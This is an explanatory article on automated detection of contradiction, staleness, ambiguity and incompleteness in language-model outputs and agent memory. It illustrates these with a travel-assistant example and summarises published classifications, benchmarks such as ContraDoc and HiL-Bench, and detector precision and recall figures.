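# Automated detection of contradiction and incompleteness in language-model outputs and agent knowledge

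## What is being checked, and against what

Automated detection of contradiction and incompleteness uses programs to find these defects in the text that language models write and in the stored knowledge that agents rely on. An agent here is a program in which a language model plans, uses tools and keeps notes from one task to the next. Most of the subject's definitions come from logic, computational linguistics and database theory.

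Suppose Ana asks such an assistant to plan her trip to a conference in Lisbon, with "a hotel near the station". One line in the assistant's memory file gives 4 May as the opening day of the conference and another gives 5 May. This is a contradiction, meaning two or more claims that cannot all be true of the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense. A third line gives Leeds as Ana's home, which was true when the assistant stored it, but she moved to Bristol in March. This is staleness. The airline's booking form requires a passport number and the file has none. This is incompleteness, the absence of information that a stated task or standard requires. Ana's request also shows ambiguity, because Lisbon has more than one large railway station and the request therefore has at least two reasonable readings that lead to different hotels. A second agent, which handles payments, works from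 its own copy of the plan with a budget of £900, although the planner has raised the figure to £1,200 in its copy. This mismatch between two records that ought to agree is a synchronisation failure.

The word "gap" covers all five, though published lists use different categories. For example, *Mind the Gap* (2026), which is about software documentation, has a separate entry for broken links. A detection operator is a repeatable procedure that takes claims or records and flags one kind of gap.

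### What a checker can compare

A checker can compare passages within a single output, such as Ana's finished itinerary, or compare the whole output with an outside text. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a common distinction between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a particular source. An itinerary that copies a wrong date from the conference website is faithful to the website but not factual.

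When there are several answers to the same question, the checker compares them with each other. If the assistant answers 4 May in two of five runs and 5 May in the other three, at least two runs are wrong, whatever the real date.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, compare each of an agent's memories with the interaction history that was available when the agent wrote it. The note about Leeds followed from what Ana had told the assistant by then, so an auditor who checked it against today's facts would mistake a later change for an error in writing the note. Liu and Zhao also point out that a valid memory can look unsupported because its citations leave out the relevant evidence. An unsupported memory can also look valid, as when an agent combines two true notes that Ana chose an aisle seat into a single note that she always wants an aisle seat.

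The object being checked can also be a whole document collection. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) take one fact and check whether anything in the collection contradicts it. A checker that compares the records of several agents needs a rule about which entries must match, since a payments agent doesn't need to store Ana's seat preference.

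### Splitting a text into claims

Most of these comparisons begin by breaking the text into claims, which are short statements that a reader can judge true or false without the surrounding text. *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long generated texts, uses the related term "atomic fact" for a short sentence containing one piece of information.

The splitting is usually a job for a language model, and it takes several steps. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a system called Claimify that goes through an answer sentence by sentence:

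- Selection. The model decides whether the sentence has any verifiable content and strips out the rest. From "the charming Hotel Aurora opened in 2019", the opening date would survive and the charm would not.
- Disambiguation. The model looks for words with unclear reference ("They will update the policy next year") and for grammar that allows two readings. It asks whether a group of readers, given the context, would probably agree on one. If they would not, Claimify drops the sentence, including any part of it that was clear.
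- Decomposition. The model rewrites what remains as separate claims that make sense out of context, with inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extracted claims by three standards. The source text must entail each claim, meaning that if the text is true, the claim must be too. Together, the claims must cover all the verifiable content. Each claim must also keep its meaning when it stands alone. Coverage is easy to overlook, but if the extractor drops a sentence, no later step can find a contradiction in it.

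It is unclear how small a claim should be. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into one claim per state. But one could also extract "at least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists", so Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their standards.

Missing context does more damage. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashes with the host's free-market views. If an extractor returns only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker could find that Smith opposes regulating health care and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate. They therefore propose testing whether a claim has enough context by writing a second version with as much context as possible, looking up evidence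 for both, and seeing whether the verdicts differ. By that test, "the court" that halted the Florida recount in the US presidential election needs no further identification, because only one court fits.

Rewriting can also hide errors. A language model that paraphrases a faulty sentence may correct it, and the checker then passes a claim that the text never made. Oukelmoun and colleagues instruct their extractor to copy claims word for word for this reason, but a verbatim copy can be full of pronouns that are unclear without the surrounding text. The square brackets in Claimify are a partial compromise because they show which words the model added.

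### Support, contradiction and neither

Once there are claims, the basic operation is to label the relation between two texts, a task called natural language inference. The first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) instructs human annotators to choose "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if the premise does not settle the matter. A program trained to assign these labels is an entailment classifier. The alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to assess the two texts.

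Logicians define the same relations using possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could have been. As defined in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every world where all the sentences of the text are true. Two texts contradict each other if there is no world where both are true. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "Ana is in Lisbon" entails "Ana is in Portugal", but not the reverse. But if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, as *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) points out, so a checker can swap the two texts and see whether a classifier gives the same answer.

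The strict definition excludes many pairs that an ordinary reader would call contradictory. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gives the example of "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally", which could both be true if each sold the other a boat. The paper prefers a looser rule, under which two sentences contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. It also counts conflicts between reported views. In one example, eyewitnesses said that a man had jumped over a turnstile at a London Underground station, while leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually. Both reports could have been made, but a person comparing them would want to know that they conflict. The looser rule is probably more useful for screening, but a flag raised under it does not by itself prove that either statement is false.

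Under either rule the two texts have to be about the same thing, and this causes much of the difficulty. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) gives the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if there was one boat and neutral if there were two. De Marneffe and colleagues contrast this sort of case with Kennedy's murder, which happened only once, so an account placing it in Texas must conflict with one placing it in Washington.

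Datasets for training classifiers commonly assume that premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption when the premise is a passage returned by a search engine. They add a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs whose relation depends on who or what a word refers to. For example, "In 2009 he made his directorial debut" may or may not contradict "Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001", depending on who "he" is. By contrast, a passage about rare-earth deposits is neutral towards a claim about coal in Wales, whichever country the passage concerns.

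*Beyond Correctness* (2026) sets out conditions that an annotator can use to identify contradictions within one answer. Two specific passages must be about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measure. It must be impossible for both to be true, and the answer must not withdraw either one. For example, an itinerary that suggests the nine o'clock train and then withdraws the suggestion does not contradict itself.

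"Neutral" also needs care, because a claim that the source does not mention is unsupported without being contradicted. The detector that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, HallDetect, shows how this works in numbers. It cuts the source into passages and gives each claim the score

score = (highest probability of support from any passage) − (highest probability of contradiction from any passage)

If the source does not mention a hotel pool, the claim that the hotel has one might score 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. Oukelmoun and colleagues treat a claim with a score near zero as unsupported. But the claim that the conference opens on 4 May, checked against Ana's memory file with its two dates, could score 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The subtraction gives nearly the same result when the source has no relevant information and when it contradicts itself, so telling the two cases apart requires keeping both numbers.

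### Contradiction and falsehood

A contradiction guarantees that at least one claim is false, but it does not show which. The principle goes back to Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) sets out two forms of opposition. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "she is sitting" and "she is not sitting". Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. A dog cannot be both black all over and white all over, but it may be brown. Ana's two dates are contraries. If the conference opens on 6 May, both are wrong, and an assistant that deletes one will make the file consistent, but the remaining date will still lead to a missed opening.

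Consistency is therefore weak evidence of truth. If every mention of the conference in a memory file placed it in Madrid in June, the file would pass any internal check, even if the place and date were wrong. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language-model output, defines logical inconsistency as a clash between two statements in a response, whether or not either is accurate.

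Semnani and colleagues illustrate this for a collection with an example from Wikipedia. In one passage, François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, receives the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere puts the creation of the title 23 years earlier. An ordinary fact-checker assumes that the collection is consistent, so it can stop at the first passage that supports the claim. A search for inconsistency has to continue, and even after it finds the table, an editor must check the original sources to learn that the table is wrong. The search needs only one conflicting passage to establish an inconsistency, but to establish consistency it would have to rule out a conflict everywhere else in the collection.

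Checking claims in pairs is not always enough either. Suppose an output says that Ana lands at 14:00, that the journey from the airport to the hotel takes two hours, and that she checks in at the hotel at 15:00 that day. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so a classifier that compares two claims at a time has no contradictory pair to flag.

### What an empty record means

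To detect missing information, one has to decide what absence from a record means. In *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026) consider a medical agent that searches a database for contraindications between two drugs (reasons not to give them together) and gets an empty result. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the record lacks is false, so the result means that no contraindication exists. Under the open-world assumption, whatever the record lacks is unknown, so the result means only that nobody has entered one. The agent sees the same empty list in both cases, but a plan to prescribe both drugs is sound only under the closed-world assumption.

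Neither assumption works everywhere. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, note that the open-world assumption never permits the answer "no", while the closed-world assumption produces "no" when the correct answer is "unknown". The usual remedy is to close only part of the record. Its publisher declares that certain entries are complete, such as all contraindications for a named list of drugs, and everything else stays open. Another rule, the partial completeness assumption, applies automatically. If a record has at least one entry of some kind for a person, the rule is to assume that it has them all, and if it has none, to assume nothing. Under this rule, a single recorded allergy in Ana's file would imply that she has no others, which seems risky to assume when booking a restaurant and even riskier when prescribing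 a drug.

A faulty search can wrongly return no results even when the record is complete. Pharmaceutical Press warned users that its online interactions checker was reporting no interactions for combination medicines such as co-codamol, although interactions existed. The database contained the information, and users could still find it through the entries for those medicines. A closed-world reading therefore requires a working search as well as a complete record.

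Razniewski and colleagues define completeness precisely using an ideal record that contains every true statement in some domain. For a given query, the actual record is complete if it returns the same statements as the ideal one. Its recall is the number of statements it returns divided by the number the ideal record would return. In their example, a database lists two awards for Marie Curie. An outside source puts the true total at 37, which makes it possible to calculate the recall as 2/37, or about 5.4%. For some queries, no ideal record exists even in principle. Einstein played the violin, but there is no settled answer to whether going for walks or eating chocolate was also a hobby of his, so no list of his hobbies can be complete or incomplete.

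Incompleteness can be tested only against a stated standard. Ana's file omits both her shoe size and her passport number, but only the missing passport number is a defect, because the airline's form requires it. A checker that examines only the claims in a text will miss such gaps and may give the text a higher score because of them. *FActScore* measures the share of a text's atomic facts that a chosen source supports, so a model can score higher by writing less.

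### Measuring a detector

Four measures describe how well a detection operator works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are defective, and a detector flags 60 claims, 40 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flags that are right | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| Recall | share of defects that the detector flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | share of sound items that the detector flags | 20 of 950, or 2.1% |
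| AUROC | chance that a random defective item scores higher than a random sound one | needs scores (see below) |

A detector's recall and a database's recall are different quantities based on the same idea. Precision and the false-alarm rate both depend on the number of wrong flags but have different denominators, so a detector can have a low false-alarm rate and poor precision, especially where defects are rare. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is less informative here because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 95%. Many studies combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.73 in the example.

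AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to detectors that return a score instead of a plain yes or no. It measures how often a defective claim scores higher than a sound one. If two defective claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the defective claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, explains that a perfect detector gets 1.0 and one that does no better than a coin flip gets 0.5.

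A user of such a detector still has to choose a threshold. If the detector flags everything above 0.7, it catches one of the two defects and raises no false alarms, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. At 0.35, it catches both defects but also flags one sound claim, so recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 67%. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases. Google describes this trade-off as common and says the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For the two drugs, missing a contraindication would normally be much worse than querying a pharmacist needlessly, which is a reason to choose the lower threshold.

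## How the kinds of gap are classified

A detector's recall on contradictions doesn't measure how well it finds omissions, so any comparison of detectors depends on what each study counts as a contradiction or an omission. Published classifications differ on this, largely because researchers built them for different purposes.

### Four classifications

Lorenzo Masoero's *Mind the Gap* describes a system at Amazon that repairs the customer documentation of an A/B testing service, which companies use to compare versions of a product. It sorts documentation gaps into five types:

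- Missing. The documentation does not cover the topic, as when a feature ships without a page.
- Stale. The documentation describes outdated behaviour, such as the old value of a threshold that has since changed in the code.
- Contradictory. Two sources conflict. A tutorial recommends method A and the reference guide recommends method B.
- Ambiguous. The topic has coverage, but the coverage is underspecified. An example is "may take some time" with no upper limit.
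- Broken cross-reference. A link is dead or leads to the wrong place.

The type of gap determines which program repairs it. One program drafts new text for missing entries from the production source code, and another edits the existing section for the other four types.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents notice when they need to ask a human for help. Annotators took well-specified programming and database tasks and planted three to five "blockers" of three kinds in them. Missing information is a required value that appears nowhere in the task. An ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each leading to a different solution. Contradictory information consists of specifications that no single solution can satisfy.

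Singh, Jaidka and Kan (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, work with Community Notes, the short notes that users of X write to add context to misleading posts. Their system, GitSearch, lists what a tweet and its existing notes leave open and attaches a search query to each item. Its six types are:

- unsubstantiated claim, a factual assertion without evidence
- source verification, for a source that the writer names but does not link, or that needs checking
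- vague reference, such as "some studies"
- missing context, such as "crime increased 50%" with no period or place
- missing coverage, where the existing notes ignore part of what the tweet claims
- contradiction, where notes conflict with each other or a tweet conflicts with itself.

Semnani and colleagues classified 331 inconsistent facts from Wikipedia into seven types by what the disagreement was about, so all seven are types of contradiction.

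| Kind of gap | *Mind the Gap* | Trinh and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Semnani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 92 gaps in software documentation | 1,131 blockers in coding and database tasks | tweets and their notes | 331 inconsistent facts in Wikipedia |
| Incompleteness | missing (over 90%) | missing information (42.1%) | unsubstantiated claim, source verification, missing context, missing coverage | none |
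| Ambiguity | ambiguous | ambiguous request (36.1%) | vague reference | none |
| Contradiction | contradictory | contradictory information (21.8%) | contradiction | numerical (54.7%), logical (17.5%), definition (10.6%), temporal (7.9%), named entity (6.0%), categorical (2.1%), spatial (1.2%) |
| Staleness | stale | none | none | none |
| Synchronisation failure | broken cross-reference | none | none | none |

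The rows match only roughly. *Mind the Gap* classifies a delay with no stated limit as "ambiguous", but Trinh and colleagues classify a question about "quick pit stops" with no stated time limit as missing information. Their contradictions are often between instructions, which a program can follow or break but which are not true or false. Semnani and colleagues count two articles as inconsistent if they define a term differently, although a strict contradiction requires both to use the term in the same sense.

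Other lists mostly keep the three-way split. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which covers descriptions of research ideas, lists two subtypes of ambiguity, five of incompleteness and three of inconsistency. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software design proposals, uses omission, ambiguity and inconsistency, plus a fourth category, "ineffectiveness".

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) classifies conflicting search results differently, including types of disagreement in which no source need be wrong. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the counts for 458 queries. The sources agreed on 161, gave different answers that could all be correct on 115, and differed over a matter of opinion or contested research on another 115. The remaining 67 involved a factual question on which some sources were out of date (62) or wrong (5). A detector that flagged every difference between sources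 would mostly flag differences that need no correction.

### Why the shares differ

Over 90% of the gaps in *Mind the Gap* were missing documentation, compared with 42% of the blockers in HiL-Bench. These figures measure different things because Masoero's system found its gaps during use, while Trinh and colleagues selected their blockers.

At Amazon, an agent drafts an answer to a support ticket from the documentation alone, and an engineer resolves the ticket independently. If the engineer supplies something that the agent could not, the system records a gap. At least 62 of the 92 gaps came from tickets. This method is good at finding missing information because people file tickets when they cannot find an answer. A separate component checks for stale pages whenever the code changes, but it covered only the code packages on its list and recorded nothing during the 43-day trial. The 90%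 figure therefore partly reflects what the system was able to check. Masoero expects more stale gaps in services whose settings change quickly, and more contradictions where several people maintain the documentation.

In HiL-Bench, the annotators controlled the mix of blocker types. They also rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a default of three retries, and any that lacked a single definite resolution, which would rule out many ordinary omissions. The mix also varies by task, with contradictions making up 31.3% of the blockers in the programming tasks but 13.4% in the database tasks. None of these percentages estimates how often an agent would meet each type in real work.

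*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 51 defects that a language model found in the written instructions of a multi-agent system. The largest category, with 12 defects (23.5%), was stale references to Jira, a ticket-tracking tool. They were left over from a single earlier redesign, in which one part of the system stopped creating Jira tickets. Seven more defects were gaps in coverage of a recent extension.

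An auditor reading a text may also undercount its omissions. In *SLR-Eval*, AI agents reviewing design proposals met only 22.8% of the grading criteria for omissions, their worst result among the four classes. This suggests that some of the difference between an audit and a support queue comes from omissions the auditor misses.

### Cases on the boundary

Suppose the Leeds entry in Ana's file is dated January and another entry, dated April, gives Bristol. The two conflict only if a checker ignores the dates. Semnani and colleagues' detector sometimes raised false alarms of this kind by comparing facts from different periods when the extracted claims had no dates. When the dates are taken into account, the Leeds entry is stale if the assistant still treats it as Ana's current address. Otherwise, it is a record of a past address.

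Semnani and colleagues' "temporal" type covers conflicting dates, durations or sequences of events, and it overlaps with their "numerical" type. For example, one Wikipedia article gave the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while another gave a 1902 birth date that would make him 34. They classed this as a numerical discrepancy.

Differences in definition are harder to classify. One guidebook might give Lisbon about half a million inhabitants and another nearly three million, because one counts the city and the other the metropolitan area. If both state which area they count, there is nothing to correct, but if neither does, "Lisbon" is ambiguous. Rounding can also make a difference hard to classify. One Wikipedia article converted New York's five-cent subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money, and another converted it to $1.70. The annotators did not label this an inconsistency, because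 the first article might have rounded.

A rule can also have an exception that nobody wrote down. Suppose Ana's employer requires staff to book the cheapest fare, but the finance team always exempts overnight flights. The written policy is clear and consistent but incomplete. Now suppose a second document grants the exemption. An agent booking an overnight flight then has conflicting instructions, unless another rule gives the exemption priority. Trinh and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one line of a specification favours preserving attribution in web addresses and another favours removing it. They class it as contradictory but note that a precedence rule would settle it, so one could equally say that the rule is missing.

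For network protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages, there is a more exact test. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, take a device in some state *s* that receives a message *m*, and count the next states that the specification allows:

- exactly one: the case is well specified
- none: the specification is silent, and its editors need to write a rule
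- two or more: the text is too loose, and its editors need to narrow it or make the choice explicit.

One 5G specification has no rule for a request to release a connection that the receiving device does not have. Dang and colleagues call a missing rule a "gap", a narrower sense of the word than the one used here, and a rule that is too loose a "fork". These categories separate incompleteness from ambiguity clearly, but only after somebody has thought of the state and message to check.

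Ordinary requests rarely allow such a count, and they are often ambiguous because a fact is missing. Trinh and colleagues class "quick pit stops" as missing information and "early days of the platform" as ambiguous, although neither phrase gives a cut-off. In GitSearch's material, one tweet said only "FIRED." Two existing notes treated it as a claim that Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, had lost his job. A third treated it as a wish, because the tweet replied to a post saying that Powell must resign. GitSearch recorded a contradiction between the notes, but they conflicted because the tweet was ambiguous without the earlier post, which the system did not have.

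### A decision procedure

The following questions assign each case to one type, given a stated task and date. The first "yes" decides.

1. Would every way of resolving the matter lead to the same answer or action, or did the writer leave the choice open on purpose? Then there is no gap to report.
2. Should one record follow another, as a copy follows its original, and does it differ? This is a synchronisation failure.
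3. Was a claim true when someone stored it, and is it false now? This is staleness.
4. After the checker adds the dates, subjects and definitions that the texts supply, is it still impossible for all the claims to be true, or for anyone to follow all the instructions? This is a contradiction.
5. Does the wording have two or more reasonable readings that a checker could list from the material at hand? This is ambiguity.
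6. Does the task require something that the material does not supply? This is incompleteness.

When Dang and colleagues gave strong language models whole specifications without further structure, about a third of the defects the models reported were choices that the standard deliberately leaves open.

The procedure changes several published labels:

| Case | Published label | Label under the procedure |
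|---|---|---|
| "Quick pit stops", with no time limit | missing | incompleteness |
| "Early days of the platform" | ambiguous | incompleteness |
| "Overall" rating, with seven similar columns to choose from | missing | ambiguity |
| One requirement that changes to a default country must update the screen, and another that the program should ignore some of those changes | ambiguous | contradiction |
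| "May take some time" | ambiguous | incompleteness |
| Documentation with an old threshold | stale | synchronisation failure |
| "FIRED." | contradiction | ambiguity |

The classification is still partly arbitrary. The old threshold is stale and also does not match the code, and it gets its label only because question 2 comes before question 3. If question 6 came first, nearly everything would be classified as incompleteness, because a contradiction can be described as a missing precedence rule and an ambiguous phrase as a missing definition. Question 3 can also require history that the checker does not have. If the conference moved from 4 May to 5 May, the 4 May date in Ana's file is stale, but if someone mistyped the date, the two dates contradict each other.

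People and models will also differ on what counts as a contradiction. In *Mind the Gap*, three LLM judges compared the agent's claims with engineers' answers. All three agreed on 79% of the claims that the majority judged correct, but on only 39% of those that the majority judged to be contradicted by the engineer.

### Results by type in GitSearch

GitSearch works in three stages. A language model lists the gaps and gives each a priority from 1 to 5. A model with web search then looks for evidence on them and writes a short article. Finally, a model writes a note using only that article. Singh and colleagues tested GitSearch on 488 tweets from 2025 that already had a human-written note rated helpful. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, it produced notes for 484. On a sample of 100 tweets, human evaluators preferred its notes to the human-written ones 69% of the time. They also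 preferred its notes 59% of the time to notes the same model wrote after searching without a list of gaps. This comparison is better evidence that the list helps.

To compare the types of gap, an LLM judge scored each note against the human-written one on scales from 1 to 5. Notes on tweets with contradictions or unsubstantiated claims scored above 3.8 for addressing the tweet's main claim, while those on tweets with vague references scored about 3.27. Vague references also scored lowest for agreement with the facts in the human note, at about 1.91, compared with 2.2 to 2.3 for missing context and missing coverage. Singh and colleagues rank vague references lowest on every measure, but the completeness score for vague references, about 2.27, is level with the scores for missing context and missing coverage.

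One failure shows why vague references are difficult. A tweet read, "I thought Tucker said this doesn't exist?", and an existing note mentioned an unnamed "document". GitSearch made identifying the document its top priority but never found it. The search stage interpreted "this" as *moharebeh*, an offence under Iranian law, and the final note answered a different question from the one in the tweet. The note scored 1 out of 5 on every measure except technical quality.

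These scores are for finished notes, so they measure finding a gap and filling it together. In a separate check of 100 cases, the gaps that the model listed were accurate 85.4% of the time. The six types were sufficient in 82 of 100 sampled cases, and the most common problem they didn't cover was a claim that cited poor evidence.

The ranking by type is also uncertain. The judge's helpfulness scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Tweets with existing notes also scored 0.32 points higher on addressing the main claim than tweets without them. Since notes can conflict only where they exist, some of the advantage for contradictions may come from the extra context in the notes.

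## Contradictions inside one text

When a text contradicts itself, a checker can find the defect without any outside source. The most direct method pairs every extracted claim with every other and has an entailment classifier or an LLM judge score each pair for contradiction. It then reports the highest-scoring pairs, or all pairs above a threshold. In Ana's memory file, the two opening dates would score high, while an opening date and her seat preference would score low. A reviewer sees the two short statements side by side and can dismiss a wrong flag in seconds, but there can be a great many wrong flags.

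### False alarms from comparing pairs

A text with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of claims, so 40 claims make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, it raises about eight false alarms. If the text also has two real contradictions and the classifier finds both, only two of about ten flags are correct, a precision of about 20%. A 40-claim text with no contradictions would almost always get at least one flag. Doubling the claims to 80 gives 3,160 pairs and about 32 false alarms. To average one false alarm per ten texts of 40 claims, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.013%.

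Contradictions can be rare among the pairs of claims in a text. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) includes a test item with 56 claims from medical abstracts, in which three pairs contradict each other. In one pair, one claim is that smoking protects against a form of kidney cancer, and the other is that smoking increases the risk. The 56 claims make 1,540 pairs, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 15 false alarms, compared with three real contradictions.

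Published precision figures can hide this problem. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports 95.1% precision and 78.7% recall for an LLM judge that compares new passages with stored ones. The judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 396 pairs that did not conflict (2.3%). Its precision was high because more than a third of the pairs it saw (221 of 617) did conflict. With the same error rates on 780 pairs containing two contradictions, it would raise about 18 false alarms, and its precision would be around 8%.

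The same judge made most of its false alarms on neutral pairs. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it flagged 30.7% of pairs where the evidence did not settle the claim and 11.3% of pairs where the evidence supported it. Most pairs of claims within a single text are neutral, because two claims usually concern different things. But many are so unrelated that a judge should rarely mistake them for contradictions, so the false-alarm rate for a whole text is probably well below 30.7%.

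One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare each claim only with its K nearest neighbours in meaning, a method listed in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026). With 40 claims and K = 5, this takes at most 200 comparisons. It can miss contradictions between claims that look unrelated, such as "Ana first arrives in Lisbon at 23:30 on Monday" and "Ana has dinner near the castle at eight on Monday".

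*Privacy Washing* (2026) applied filters to naturally occurring contradictions in real privacy policies. In one collection, an entailment classifier flagged 704 pairs of statements, and 263 of these also passed a similarity test. Judges confirmed only 25 of the 263, or 9.5%. They also confirmed 8 of 30 pairs left over from an earlier run, all of a kind that one of the filters discards as likely false alarms, so filtering probably lost some real contradictions too. On legal documents with planted contradictions, *LegalWiz* (2025) found that combining an entailment classifier with a language model gave the best balance of precision and recall.

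### Reading the whole text at once

The alternative is to give a model the whole text and ask for any contradictions in it. This takes one call, and the input includes context that isolated claims lack, such as a sentence that withdraws an earlier suggestion. The model can also detect a set of claims that conflict together although no two of them do. But if it reports no contradictions, there is no record of which passages it compared.

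*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on the related task of finding statements in a summary that its source article does not support. Across four models from 2024, reading the whole summary and reasoning step by step gave an average F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for splitting it into claims first. Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 did slightly better when the summary was split. Models detected more faulty summaries when asked to list every error than when asked only for a yes or no, but they also raised more false alarms.

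*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) is the standard test for self-contradiction. GPT-4 wrote statements that contradicted news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages. A program then either inserted such a statement into the document or replaced the original sentence with it. The program kept only versions that still read fluently, and two human annotators checked each one. The dataset has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without. It distinguishes eight kinds of contradiction, and a document can belong to more than one.

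| Kind | Example | Documents | Located by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | all the donors are aged 20 to 45, and one is 70 | 65 | 87.7% |
| Negation | a woman donated a kidney, and never did | 87 | 85.1% |
| Content | she gave it to a stranger, and to a close friend | 288 | 74.7% |
| Relation | Jane is Tom's wife, and his sister | 25 | 72.0% |
| Factual (needs outside knowledge) | a road is in New York, and in California | 54 | 66.7% |
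| Opinion | a doctor praises a project, and dislikes it | 101 | 61.4% |
| Causal | someone slams a door, and it opens as a result | 36 | 55.6% |
| Emotion | rescuers search worriedly, and happily | 86 | 50.0% |

The last column comes from an easy version of the task. Li and colleagues told the model that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences. Picking sentences at random would have succeeded 16% of the time.

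Without that hint, GPT-4 did much worse. It detected 8% of the contradictory documents when asked only for a yes or no, and 39% when it also had to quote the conflicting sentences. Its quotations included the planted sentence in 92.7% of the documents it detected this way. On a sample of 150 documents, people correctly located 26.7% of the contradictions, and GPT-4 located 34.7%.

In the easy version, GPT-4 located 89.0% of the contradictions whose two sides were more than four sentences apart but only 50.7% of those within one sentence, so distance did not seem to be the obstacle. Li and colleagues think the mix of contradiction types explains the difference, since emotional contradictions, for example, are most common in stories.

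### A right verdict with the wrong evidence

A model can correctly answer that a document contradicts itself but quote the wrong sentences, so an editor doesn't know what to correct. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, measured the verdict and the quoted evidence separately. They joined ContraDoc documents in pairs to produce 224 longer documents, each with two planted contradictions. They ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on each document several times, took the majority verdict and pooled the quotations.

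GPT-4o's verdict was right for 88% of these documents, but it quoted both planted sentences in only about 5%. On average it quoted 39% of the planted sentences, which implies that it quoted exactly one in roughly seven documents out of ten. The prompt asked whether there were "any" self-contradictions, so GPT-4o may have stopped after finding the first. An editor who relied on its quotations would correct that one and miss the other.

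To find the rest, Tan and colleagues delete the quoted sentences, ask the same question about what remains, and repeat until the model answers "no". On the original ContraDoc documents, GPT-4o quoted 63% of the planted sentences with this method, up from 54%, and the average number of sentences it quoted tripled from 2.1 to 6.4. A final call that asked the model to keep only the truly inconsistent sentences cut the average to 2.3 but lowered the share of planted sentences to 57%.

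*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest ContraDoc results, from October 2026. It tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and several "decision models", cheaper systems that return a label and a probability instead of text.

| Model | What the prompt asked for | Contradictory documents missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | yes or no | 92% | under 1% |
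| GPT-4 (2023) | verdict and quotations | 61% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | verdict and quotations | 24% | 40% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | the same, then a review of its own answer | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol (2026) | verdict and probability | 31% | 13% |

GPT-6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-4o with a self-review, which is surprising given how much models improved in between. But the prompts differ, and Liu and colleagues asked for no explanation. GPT-6 Sol took about two seconds per answer, so it may have done little reasoning. Some of its false alarms could also be contradictions that were already in the original documents.

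Perplexity's decision model caught 91% of the contradictions that the program created by inserting a sentence, but 32% of those it created by replacing one. An inserted sentence contradicts a statement that is still in the text, whereas a replacement removes that statement and so conflicts only with what the rest of the document says or implies. Replacements make up 271 of the 449 cases.

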